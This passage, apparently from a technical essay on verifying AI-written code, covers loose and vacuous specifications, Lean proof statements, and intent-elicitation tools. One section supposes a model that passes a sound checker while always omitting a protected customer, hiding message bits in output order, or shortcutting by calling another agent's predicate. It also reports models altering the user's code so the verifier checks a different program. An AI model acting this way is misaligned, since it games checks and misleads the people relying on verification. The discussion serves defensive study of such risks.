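The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids duplicates. But a method that always returns the empty list meets both conditions, because an empty list has no elements to violate them. Dafny would accept this method, and the proof would be valid.

Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". People who know what "common elements" means can easily read the missing requirement into the formula, as they do with a missing G in LTL. Replacing `==>` in the first line with `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes the specification by also requiring every element in both lists to be in the result.

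### Measuring how loose a specification is

An automated test found the mistake that the reviewers had missed. It starts with inputs and their right outputs, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

rejection rate = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

The specification must also accept the unaltered outputs, because one that rejected everything would reject 100% of the altered ones. The test doesn't require a program, so developers can run it before the model has proposed any code.

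Suppose the two lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the right output is [2, 3]. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) alters lists by changing, inserting or deleting an element. Here are five alterations of that kind:

| Altered output | Alteration | Specification with `==>` | Specification with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | 3 changed to 4 | rejects | rejects |
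| [2, 3, 1] | 1 inserted | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | 3 inserted | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | 3 deleted | accepts | rejects |
| [3] | 2 deleted | accepts | rejects |

The original specification rejects 60% of the altered outputs, and the repaired one rejects all of them. The original accepts exactly the altered outputs with something missing, and this pattern is more useful than the percentage. The rates also depend on the choice of alterations, since both specifications would have rejected every output in a test that only inserted elements.

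Both specifications also accept [3, 2]. If the user doesn't care about order, this output is also right, and counting it as wrong would make a good specification look too loose. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes this problem and its opposite. The task was to pick the odd numbers out of a list, and an earlier mutation method accepted a specification that did not require the original order. For the input [5, 2, 3], the right output is [5, 3]. No single change, insertion or deletion turns that into [3, 5], so a specification that ignores order can reject every altered output and still be too loose.

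The wrong outputs used to test a specification should resemble mistakes that people and models make. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose them, including results that are off by one. One of its examples is a method that returns the largest element of a list, m, with a postcondition that requires only m ≥ 0. If the right answer is 7, this postcondition accepts 5, 6, 8, 9 and 0, so its rejection rate on those five wrong outputs is zero. If it were tested only on negative outputs, its rejection rate would be 100%.

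Another way to measure looseness is to alter the program and count how many faulty versions fail verification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this measure with a Java method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification that required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so `b` could become `Q`, and a capital could become anything. Its precondition was also too strict, excluding characters such as `+` that the method handles correctly.

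This specification caught 36% of 33 altered programs. A specification that required nothing caught 9%, because the verifier failed on some programs for unrelated reasons. An exact specification caught only 94%, because two of the programs behaved just like the original. A developer can't tell from these percentages which part of the specification to change, or whether to make it looser or stricter.

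Misu and colleagues score preconditions and postconditions separately, testing each on cases it should accept and cases it should reject. A rejection counts only if the solver proves it, and the score leaves out cases the solver can't decide. Their combined measure for postconditions matched two experienced Java programmers' judgments of adequacy on 67 out of 100 specifications, so it is a rough guide.

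### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

A verifier can accept a program that has no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens when a model writes both the specification and the program. They applied three checks in order:

1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate (a named condition) or function that the specification defines.
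3. The specification captures what the task requires, as far as tests can tell.

They first reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a model solves a programming task in Dafny and a compiler translates the result into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions for each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to the specification, and 1.9% passed the second check. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% passed it.

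The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which the researchers had copied from the original pipeline. It contained a method without a postcondition, followed by some expected results. Dafny assumes such expectations during verification and tests them only when the program runs. So it had proved that the programs were well formed and would terminate, but not that they did what the task asked. Most of them probably did, since 92.6% of all the solutions passed HumanEval's basic tests.

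Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a predicate. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully determines the result. A postcondition can also refer to a predicate that is always true. The share of accepted HumanEval solutions with a meaningful postcondition could therefore be above or below 1.9%, but it cannot exceed 5.3%, because only 5.3% had any postcondition.

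Their own pipeline, VCG, enforces the second check and translates the verified Dafny code into Rust. The researchers then ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

| Tasks | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

These failures could come from a specification that is too loose, or from mistakes in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The researchers did not work out how many failures each of these caused.

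The specifications were often inadequate even when the programs passed the hidden tests. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed these tests, only 535 also passed checks on their preconditions and postconditions. These checks included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. The other 781 programs may be correct, but their specifications need review before anyone reuses them to filter new programs.

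### Specifications that models write

Misu and colleagues found similar gaps in 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools produced the rest. Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the verifier checked a different program from the one the user supplied. Only 35.6% accepted most correct outputs and rejected most incorrect ones. The strongest of the six models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several were much older.

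*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, each describing a fault in a real software project that the model has to fix. The researchers prepared a reference specification for each issue, using the fix that the project had accepted. In one issue, the edges of a plot were cut off. The specification for that issue requires every point to lie inside the plot's boundaries and each boundary to touch a point. Without the second condition, a plot that was far too large would pass.

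| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code only | 85.0% |
| The location of the necessary changes | 88.2% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A verifier and the reference specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. A correct specification helped partly because it showed where to make the changes, but it still added 6.9 percentage points over giving the location alone. The model gained almost nothing from writing its own specification, even though it could usually write a program that met that specification.

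In a separate test, the model was asked only for a specification and a program that meets it. Three model judges, which could run candidate programs through the verifier, approved 56% of the specifications. The most common fault, found on 42.5% of issues, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. Suppose a fix has to change how a program both saves and loads files. A specification that covers only saving could reject every altered version of the saved file, and so have a perfect rejection rate, without placing any condition on loading. Only 3.9% of the specifications admitted a faulty version of something they did cover.

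In the experiment where the model also fixed the issue, the judges rejected the specifications for 92% of the unresolved issues and 51% of the resolved ones. Poor specifications may have led to poor fixes, but difficult issues are also harder to specify and to fix.

Ma and colleagues also found that the benchmark's hidden tests are a loose specification. When the model worked without a specification, its fixes passed these tests on 425 of the 500 issues. For 134 of those 425, an auditor wrote a further test that the accepted fix passed and the model's fix failed. That is 32% of the passing fixes, or 26.8% of all 500 issues, which is the figure the paper reports.

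Some evidence suggests that loose specifications are less of a problem on short tasks. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, six models wrote Rocq specifications for HumanEval. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05% of the tasks and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. Many specifications were not valid Rocq code, and others failed because the model that wrote the proofs could not prove that they accepted the right outputs. Specifications by human experts passed that stage only 30.49% of the time. But every specification that passed it also passed the test on wrong outputs. That test was lenient, since a specification failed only if a model could prove that it accepted a wrong output.

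A specification for a larger system needs to state how the system's parts interact. TLA+ is a language for describing such systems, including databases spread over many computers. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, most of them small or old. With the best prompting method for each measure, 26.6% of the open-weight models' specifications were well formed and 8.6% passed a model checker. Newer models would probably do better, but passing is informative only if the specification's properties are worth checking.

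In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, from March 2026, Hillel Wayne writes that models tend to write obvious properties and miss subtle ones. One project's specification allowed a program to import data if the policy accepted unsigned data or the data was signed. The model had added a check that the program cannot import unsigned data when the policy forbids it. This follows from the definition, so the check could never reveal a fault in the design. The more valuable properties concern simultaneous events or faults that appear several steps after their cause. For example, a database should never return an old version of data after storing a newer one.

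An expert did get a model to write a property of that kind, so users' inexperience may be part of the problem. Wayne and a client also asked Claude for a property requiring that something eventually happen, and could not get a good one. Wayne warned that these observations might be out of date within months.

### What a Lean proof leaves for people to read

Mathematicians face the same problem with AI-written proofs. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement in the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

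The post gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A more dangerous slip would be to require n to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No numbers would satisfy the conditions, so a very short proof would pass. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, but points out that checking the statement takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

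That work can still be considerable, because a short statement may depend on long definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the formal statement that the company Axiom Math proved requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof gives less assurance against a definition that admits too much, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

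A file can also prove a true and interesting theorem that is not the paper's main result. The Xena post counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of these comparisons had still not been done, although according to the Xena post there is no reason to expect them to fail.

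A formal statement sometimes differs from the conjecture it is meant to express. Karttunen and Adamczewski's exchange *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) discusses a case from the OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences. An AI agent had reported disproving a conjecture about one sequence, but Karttunen found that it had confused two others, A376418 and A129251. Adamczewski agreed that people should check such results by hand, because the AI systems only try to prove the formal statement they are given.

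Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof does not show that the written proof in the paper is correct. An AI system can fill a gap in the written argument or take another route, and Lean will accept the result. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters little to someone who only needs the theorem, provided its formal statement is right, but a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text.

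Besides comparing the statements, readers should compile the code, check that it uses only the stated axioms (the assumptions it takes without proof), and see whether a second, independent kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied all four tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. More kernels would not have revealed this, because kernels do not check the English text.

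### When the proposer has aims of its own

The failures described so far can all be ordinary mistakes. A loose specification is more dangerous if the model is systematically biased toward some outputs, because the model determines which passing output the user gets. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that meet φ for request x. Even with a sound filter, the user can rely only on properties that every member of A(x) has.

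Suppose a bank asks a model which of its customers are on a sanctions list, and a checker applies the "common elements" specification to the answer. An error-prone model might occasionally leave out a customer who is on both lists. A model acting to protect a particular customer could leave that name out every time, and every answer would pass. It could also give complete answers whenever that customer was not involved, so tests with other names would not detect the problem. Drawing more candidates from the same model would not help, since it could omit the name from all of them.

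Narrowing the specification removes these choices:

| Commitments | Lists that pass |
|---|---|
| Every name is on both lists, no duplicates | 326 |
| The same, and every name on both lists appears | 120 |
| The same, in alphabetical order | 1 |

The second specification removes every list that leaves somebody out. The 120 remaining lists contain the same five names in different orders, which makes no difference to the bank. The order could still carry nearly 7 bits of a hidden message, so the bank may want to require alphabetical order if that worries it.

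The risk depends on whether the permitted outputs differ in ways the user cares about, not on how many there are. It is greatest when the model can tell which outputs serve its aim and nobody examines the output afterwards. Training that rewards whatever passes the checker can lead to the same choices even if the model has no plan.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) guards against a simple shortcut of this kind. One AI agent writes eligibility conditions as a Dafny predicate, and a second is supposed to work out the same conditions independently in a program. The second agent's program can meet the postcondition by calling the first agent's predicate. Its output would satisfy φ, but the agreement between the two agents would be meaningless because the second had not worked out the conditions itself. The researchers search for such calls and remove those cases from their results.

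When a specification permits only one output, the model can either supply it or fail. The model is still useful if that output is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a very large number has only one list of prime factors in ascending order. Finding that list can be extremely hard, but a program can quickly confirm that each factor is prime and that their product is right. Most requests have more than one acceptable output, so somebody has to choose extra requirements to narrow them to one. If an agent may buy from any approved supplier within a budget, the model could always choose the same company. Requiring the lowest price would prevent that, but would also rule out a slightly more expensive supplier that delivers sooner.

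When no precise rule is acceptable, a developer can reduce one model's influence by drawing one candidate from each of several models and releasing one at random from those that pass the check. If one of three models is biased towards a particular supplier and all three candidates pass, that model's candidate determines the purchase a third of the time. This helps only if the other two models do not have the same bias.

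Narrowing also forces outputs to follow any mistake in the specification. Suppose the sanctions list contains "Aleksei Petrov", the bank's records contain "Alexey Petrov", and the specification compares names letter by letter. The only list of matches that passes leaves him out. A model that recognised both names as the same person and included him would fail the check.

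## Why the user's intent still has to be specified

A bank checking its customers against a sanctions list has to decide whether "Aleksei Petrov" and "Alexey Petrov" count as a match. A bank that fears missing a sanctioned customer will want a loose comparison, while one that freezes accounts automatically may want a strict one. A request to find customers on the sanctions list fits both, so somebody has to tell the system which comparison to use. Much simpler requests can be ambiguous in the same way, and better models do not remove the ambiguity.

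### One request, several readings

Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that repeats. Models typically write a program for the first reading. If the user meant the second, the program runs and looks right but gives the wrong result.

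The argument that somebody has to choose between the readings has four steps:

1. A request often has several readings that call for different outputs. No program can return both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4] for the same list.
2. Which reading is right is a fact about the user. Two people can type the same words and mean different things, so the words alone may not settle it.
3. A checker needs one reading. If the specification allows either result, both programs pass and the model determines which one the user gets. If it demands both results, nothing passes.
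4. A better model writes better programs for each reading, but the request contains no more information than before. The missing fact still has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose 70% of users want to keep one copy of each number and 30% want every repeated number removed entirely. A system that receives only the request cannot tell these users apart. Let a be the chance that it returns a program that fits the first reading and b the chance that it returns one that fits the second. No program fits both, so for any model a + b is at most 1, and the average success rate, 0.7a + 0.3b, is at most 70%.

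Extra knowledge can even give a request more possible interpretations. Prasad and colleagues consider a request for a regular expression that matches the countries of "North America". The term covers three countries on a narrow reading (Canada, the United States and Mexico) and 23 if it includes Central America and the Caribbean. More knowledge of geography can help a model list such definitions, but it doesn't determine which one the user's form needs.

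The argument applies only when the difference matters to the user. Someone who does not care about the order of a list has no reason to specify it. Someone with a single short list doesn't need a specification, because they can look at the result. The choice matters most when a program will run on many lists that nobody will inspect.

Drawing more candidates does not always reveal that a request is ambiguous. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Ansible, a language in which one computer, the controller, sends instructions to others. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying the file within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. The researchers meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote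 only programs for the second, possibly because Ansible's copy module does that by default. The models are old by now, but any tool that looks for disagreements between candidates would have found none among theirs.

### Inferring intent from context

People rarely give programmers exact instructions either. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, observes in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that almost all programs start from requirements in ordinary language. Brooker thinks this works because programmers apply common sense and experience from similar projects, and because they ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. Language models can now apply that kind of knowledge and ask such questions too.

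This is a good argument against making users write formulas, but it doesn't show that the intent can stay unspecified. Context settles the matter only when it contains the missing fact. If a company's existing code always uses the median, somebody at the company made that choice earlier. When a user answers a model's question, such as "mean or median?", the answer becomes part of the specification. Brooker sees these rounds of conversation as the way a specification develops, not as failures to get it right the first time.

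The difficulty arises when context makes one reading of a request likely but not certain. A model that guesses the right reading 95% of the time is wrong for one user in 20, and a checker that uses the guess will pass the wrong program for that user. Brooker acknowledges that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and the conversation should continue.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) cites eight earlier works for the finding that people often struggle to say precisely what they want, even for small and fairly clear tasks. The difficulty probably grows when an agent works alone for hours, because it makes many more choices before anyone looks at the result. However, once a team has agreed on a definition, such as what "average" means, later requests can rely on it.

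### Approving a specification that a model wrote

A model could write the specification and ask the user to approve it. This is a reasonable way to find out what the user wants, but the approval is informative only if the user would have rejected a wrong specification.

Spotting a wrong specification can be hard. For users who want repeated numbers gone, Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts:

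- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

This specification separates the two readings but is incomplete. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because the 1 occurs only once in the input. A filter that uses it could release a program that is meant to remove duplicates but adds one. The specification also accepts [4, 3, 1], whose order may or may not matter to the user.

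Prasad and colleagues expect that people asked to judge long formulas will confirm them without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Councilman and colleagues think a user has to read any specification that a model writes, because a mistake in it would lead to a proof of the wrong thing. A second model cannot check the specification in the user's place, because it has the same request and no more information about the user than the first.

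### Specifications as long as the code

Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a specification precise enough to produce a working program has to turn into code. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published a document that other people's agents are supposed to use to build the program. The document lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes whole passages of pseudocode.

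Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository.

Gonzalez mentions that Symphony's specification is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own code for the project, to show how long it already is. But it is still much shorter than the program. It also has to guide the construction of an entire program, while a filter needs only the conditions that an acceptable output must meet. Green's one-sentence condition for sorting covers every sorting program, however long the program is. A single test can separate the two readings of "remove duplicates".

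The objection is stronger for tasks that consist mostly of arbitrary decisions, such as a price list with hundreds of exceptions. No short condition implies all the exceptions, so writing the specification may take as much work as writing the program. But somebody has to make those decisions either way. Gonzalez agrees, noting that coding agents cannot read minds or supply clarity that a document lacks. In the post, Gonzalez is therefore arguing that writing specifications takes a lot of work, not that people can do without them.

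### Commitments that suit everyone

Some commitments seem to need no input from the user, since hardly anyone wants a program that crashes or leaks private keys. Developers can write such commitments once and apply them to every request. The reusable safety rules of Kamran and colleagues come close to this.

The objection is right about these commitments, and a filter should include them. But they don't determine which reading of the request the user intended. Both programs for "remove duplicates" can run without crashing, and so can one that returns the list unchanged.

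Even the meaning of "never crashes" depends on what the user wants. Suppose a function computes square roots and receives −4. It could stop with an error, return a special value, or, if the user is certain that no negative number will reach it, do anything. Returning 0 to avoid stopping would hide a mistake that an error message would have revealed. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs "never crashes" covers and whether stopping with an error counts as a crash.

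### Intent formalization

Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. It differs from translating a complete text into logic, because the request is incomplete from the start. The aim is to settle the points where a misunderstanding is likely, and to go further only if the task deserves it. Lahiri distinguishes four levels, shown here for a user who wants repeated numbers gone:

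| Level | Example | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | It runs the candidate on that list |
| Code contract | An assertion that every number in the result occurs once in the input | It evaluates the assertion each time the candidate runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition as a Dafny postcondition | A verifier proves it for all lists |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a special notation | A verified compiler generates the program from it |

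At the last level, the specification is the program, as Gonzalez predicts. The system 3DGen used AI agents to turn the prose of internet standards into descriptions of data formats. A compiler then generated C or Rust programs that read data in those formats, along with a proof that they read it correctly. This worked for 20 formats. People still have to check each description against the standard, but they don't have to check the generated code.

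Most programming involves changing existing software, which makes the user's intent harder to state. A request to "fix this bug" also implies that nearly everything else should stay the same, but the existing behaviour may include other bugs. Lahiri lists this as an open problem, along with how to decide which questions are worth a user's time.

### Judging tests

TiCoder, one of the systems Lahiri worked on, asks the user about tests. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

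1. A model writes a set of programs and a set of tests for the request.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function is undefined for this input.
5. The system discards the programs that disagree with the answer and goes back to step 3. "Undefined" discards nothing.

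Suppose a user requests a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the user wants exactly two groups of letters, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string.

TiCoder resembles PICK, but PICK computes its cases from the formulas. No method can do that for every pair of Python programs, so TiCoder depends on the model to write a test that distinguishes them.

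Fakhoury and colleagues tested the system with 15 programmers, most of them from academia. Each person did three tasks, one without help, one by judging tests, and one by typing in the right output for each test. Every task had two tests and five programs, one of which was right. Participants had to find the right program or answer that there was none.

| What the participant did | Correct evaluations |
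|---|---|
| Read the five programs | 40% |
| Judged whether tests should pass or fail, then read the remaining programs | 84% |
| Supplied the output for each test, then read the remaining programs | 64% |

Only the 84% was significantly higher than the 40%, and each figure comes from only 15 attempts. As in PICK's studies, the researchers set the descriptions that participants worked from.

Supplying outputs was harder than judging them. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 correctly said it should pass. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had shown it as the output.

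One wrong answer from the user removes every correct program, because TiCoder has no equivalent of PICK's second downvote. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test.

The researchers also simulated a user who never makes mistakes by taking the answers from a reference program. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, the first program on TiCoder's list was right for 60.7% of tasks without any answers, 76.1% after one pass-or-fail answer and 79.5% after five. Most of the improvement came from the first answer. More answers could not have raised the figure above 89.0%, because none of the 100 programs was right for the remaining 11% of tasks.

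### Confirming a readable query

Councilman and colleagues take another approach in their system Astrogator. The user reads a specification, but in a formal language that looks like English. For example, a request to copy certain files from a remote computer becomes:

`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

The words `remote` and `controller` specify which computer each path refers to, and someone who cannot program could notice if they were swapped. The language also leaves out details that a user could not judge. For example, the package that installs numpy, a Python library, is called `python3-numpy` on some systems, so the query uses just `numpy` and the verifier looks up the exact name in a database written by experts.

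The researchers describe the user's intent as the set U of all programs that the user would accept. No computer can test whether a program belongs to U. Ideally, the query defines a larger set that contains all of U, because it leaves some details open. For instance, a query to create a file may not name the file's owner. The verifier therefore also lists what a program adds or assumes, such as the existence of a certain user account, and the user can say whether these are acceptable.

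In the tests, six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of the programs worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of these (83%) and rejected 856 of the other 926 (92%). About one in five of the programs it accepted was wrong.

Of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 were for the file-copying task. These programs copied the file from the controller instead of the remote computer, which gives the right result only if the two files have the same contents. Astrogator listed matching contents as an assumption, but the test counted programs as accepted without anyone reviewing their assumptions. A user who read the assumptions could have rejected these programs.

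Some programs were wrongly rejected because the specification was too strict. For example, the database allowed only one location for the zsh shell, although two are correct. The researchers also wrote all 21 queries themselves, and no users took part, so it is still unknown how reliably ordinary users would notice a wrong query.

### Extracting specifications from prose

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) requires less reading during the process. It has a model turn a description into a formal specification one piece at a time. The model writes the top-level condition first and leaves the parts as named gaps to fill later. After each step, an SMT solver checks whether the unfinished specification can still agree with the user's examples of inputs and outputs.

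In one programming problem, a bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column of a grid, and the program has to find a cell from which one bomb destroys every wall. The description doesn't specify whether cell numbering starts at 0 or 1, but in the example, the grid has a single cell and the answer places the bomb at (1, 1). If the model writes a rule that numbers cells from 0, no way of filling the remaining gaps fits the example, so the solver rejects the rule immediately.

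With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, Expecto produced a correct specification for 103 of 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 59 of 127 harder ones from APPS. A specification counted as correct if it accepted all the known correct outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones, which is a lenient standard. Most of the specifications that failed were too loose. When the researchers withheld the three examples given with each problem, the numbers of correct specifications fell to 93 and 40.

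Lee and Heo acknowledge that the examples may not capture everything the user wants. If none of the examples for "remove duplicates" contains a repeated number, they all fit both readings of the phrase. The user therefore has to choose examples that distinguish the possible readings, and should still read the finished specification.

### Checking whether descriptions agree

An earlier system, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), looks for mistakes without asking the user anything. It starts with a program, an English comment describing it, and formal annotations such as postconditions. Dafny verifies that the program meets the annotations. For the other five checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and the system tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. For example, GPT-4 might write new code from the annotations alone, and the system would then compare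 the two programs' outputs on sample inputs. Annotations that require too little should fail this check, because they do not contain enough information to rebuild the program.

On a set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection.

Agreement between the comment, the postcondition and the program is evidence of intent only if at least one of them came from the user and is clear. Sun and colleagues assume this, since they require the comment to determine a unique result for every input. But suppose a model writes all three from the request "remove duplicates". The comment describes keeping one copy of each number, the postcondition requires it and the program does it. All six checks can pass even if the user wanted to remove every copy of any number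 that appears more than once.

### The smallest number of questions

Any method that asks the user has a minimum cost. Suppose the request has k readings and the user answers q yes-or-no questions. There are 2^q possible series of answers, and each series can lead to only one reading. To be able to reach all k readings, the system needs 2^q ≥ k, so in the worst case:

q ≥ log₂ k

Two readings need at least one answer, four need two, and a thousand need ten. "Remove duplicates" has at least four readings:

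| Reading | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [2, 1, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [2, 1] |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [2, 1] |
| Drop every repeated number | [1, 3, 4] | [] |
| Merge only neighbouring copies | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [2, 1, 2, 1] |

The system can always identify the intended reading with two questions. It first asks the user whether [2, 1, 2, 1] should become [2, 1]. If the answer is yes, the first two readings remain, and it asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the answer is no, it asks whether [2, 1, 2, 1] should become an empty list.

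This depends on having a question that splits the readings evenly. If every question can rule out only one reading, it can take up to k − 1 answers, or three in this example.

Knowing which reading is most likely reduces the average number of answers the system needs from the user, but not the minimum number needed in the worst case. Suppose one of four readings has an 85% chance of being right and the others have 5% each. If the system asks about them in order of likelihood, it needs one answer 85% of the time, two answers 5% of the time and three answers 10% of the time, an average of 1.25. Context and better models help most by lowering this average.

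People also make mistakes. To guarantee the right reading even if one answer may be wrong, the system has to allow for q + 1 possible series of answers per reading: one without a mistake, and one for each answer that could be the wrong one. No series can belong to two readings, so the condition becomes:

2^q ≥ k(q + 1)

If a request has 20 possible readings, four yes-or-no answers from the user are too few to identify the intended one, because they can distinguish at most 16. Five answers are enough if the system can ask about any grouping of the readings. Real tools need more, as PICK's study of linear temporal logic (LTL) showed.

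An open question can distinguish more readings than a yes-or-no question. If a user types the result they want for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], that one answer shows which of the four readings they meant, because each reading gives a different list. But the TiCoder study found that people make more mistakes when they have to supply the output.

The count also covers only the readings the system has listed. A user who wants the result sorted would answer no to both questions above, and the system would wrongly select the reading that merges only neighbouring copies. Adding "none of these" as a fifth possibility raises the minimum from two answers to three.
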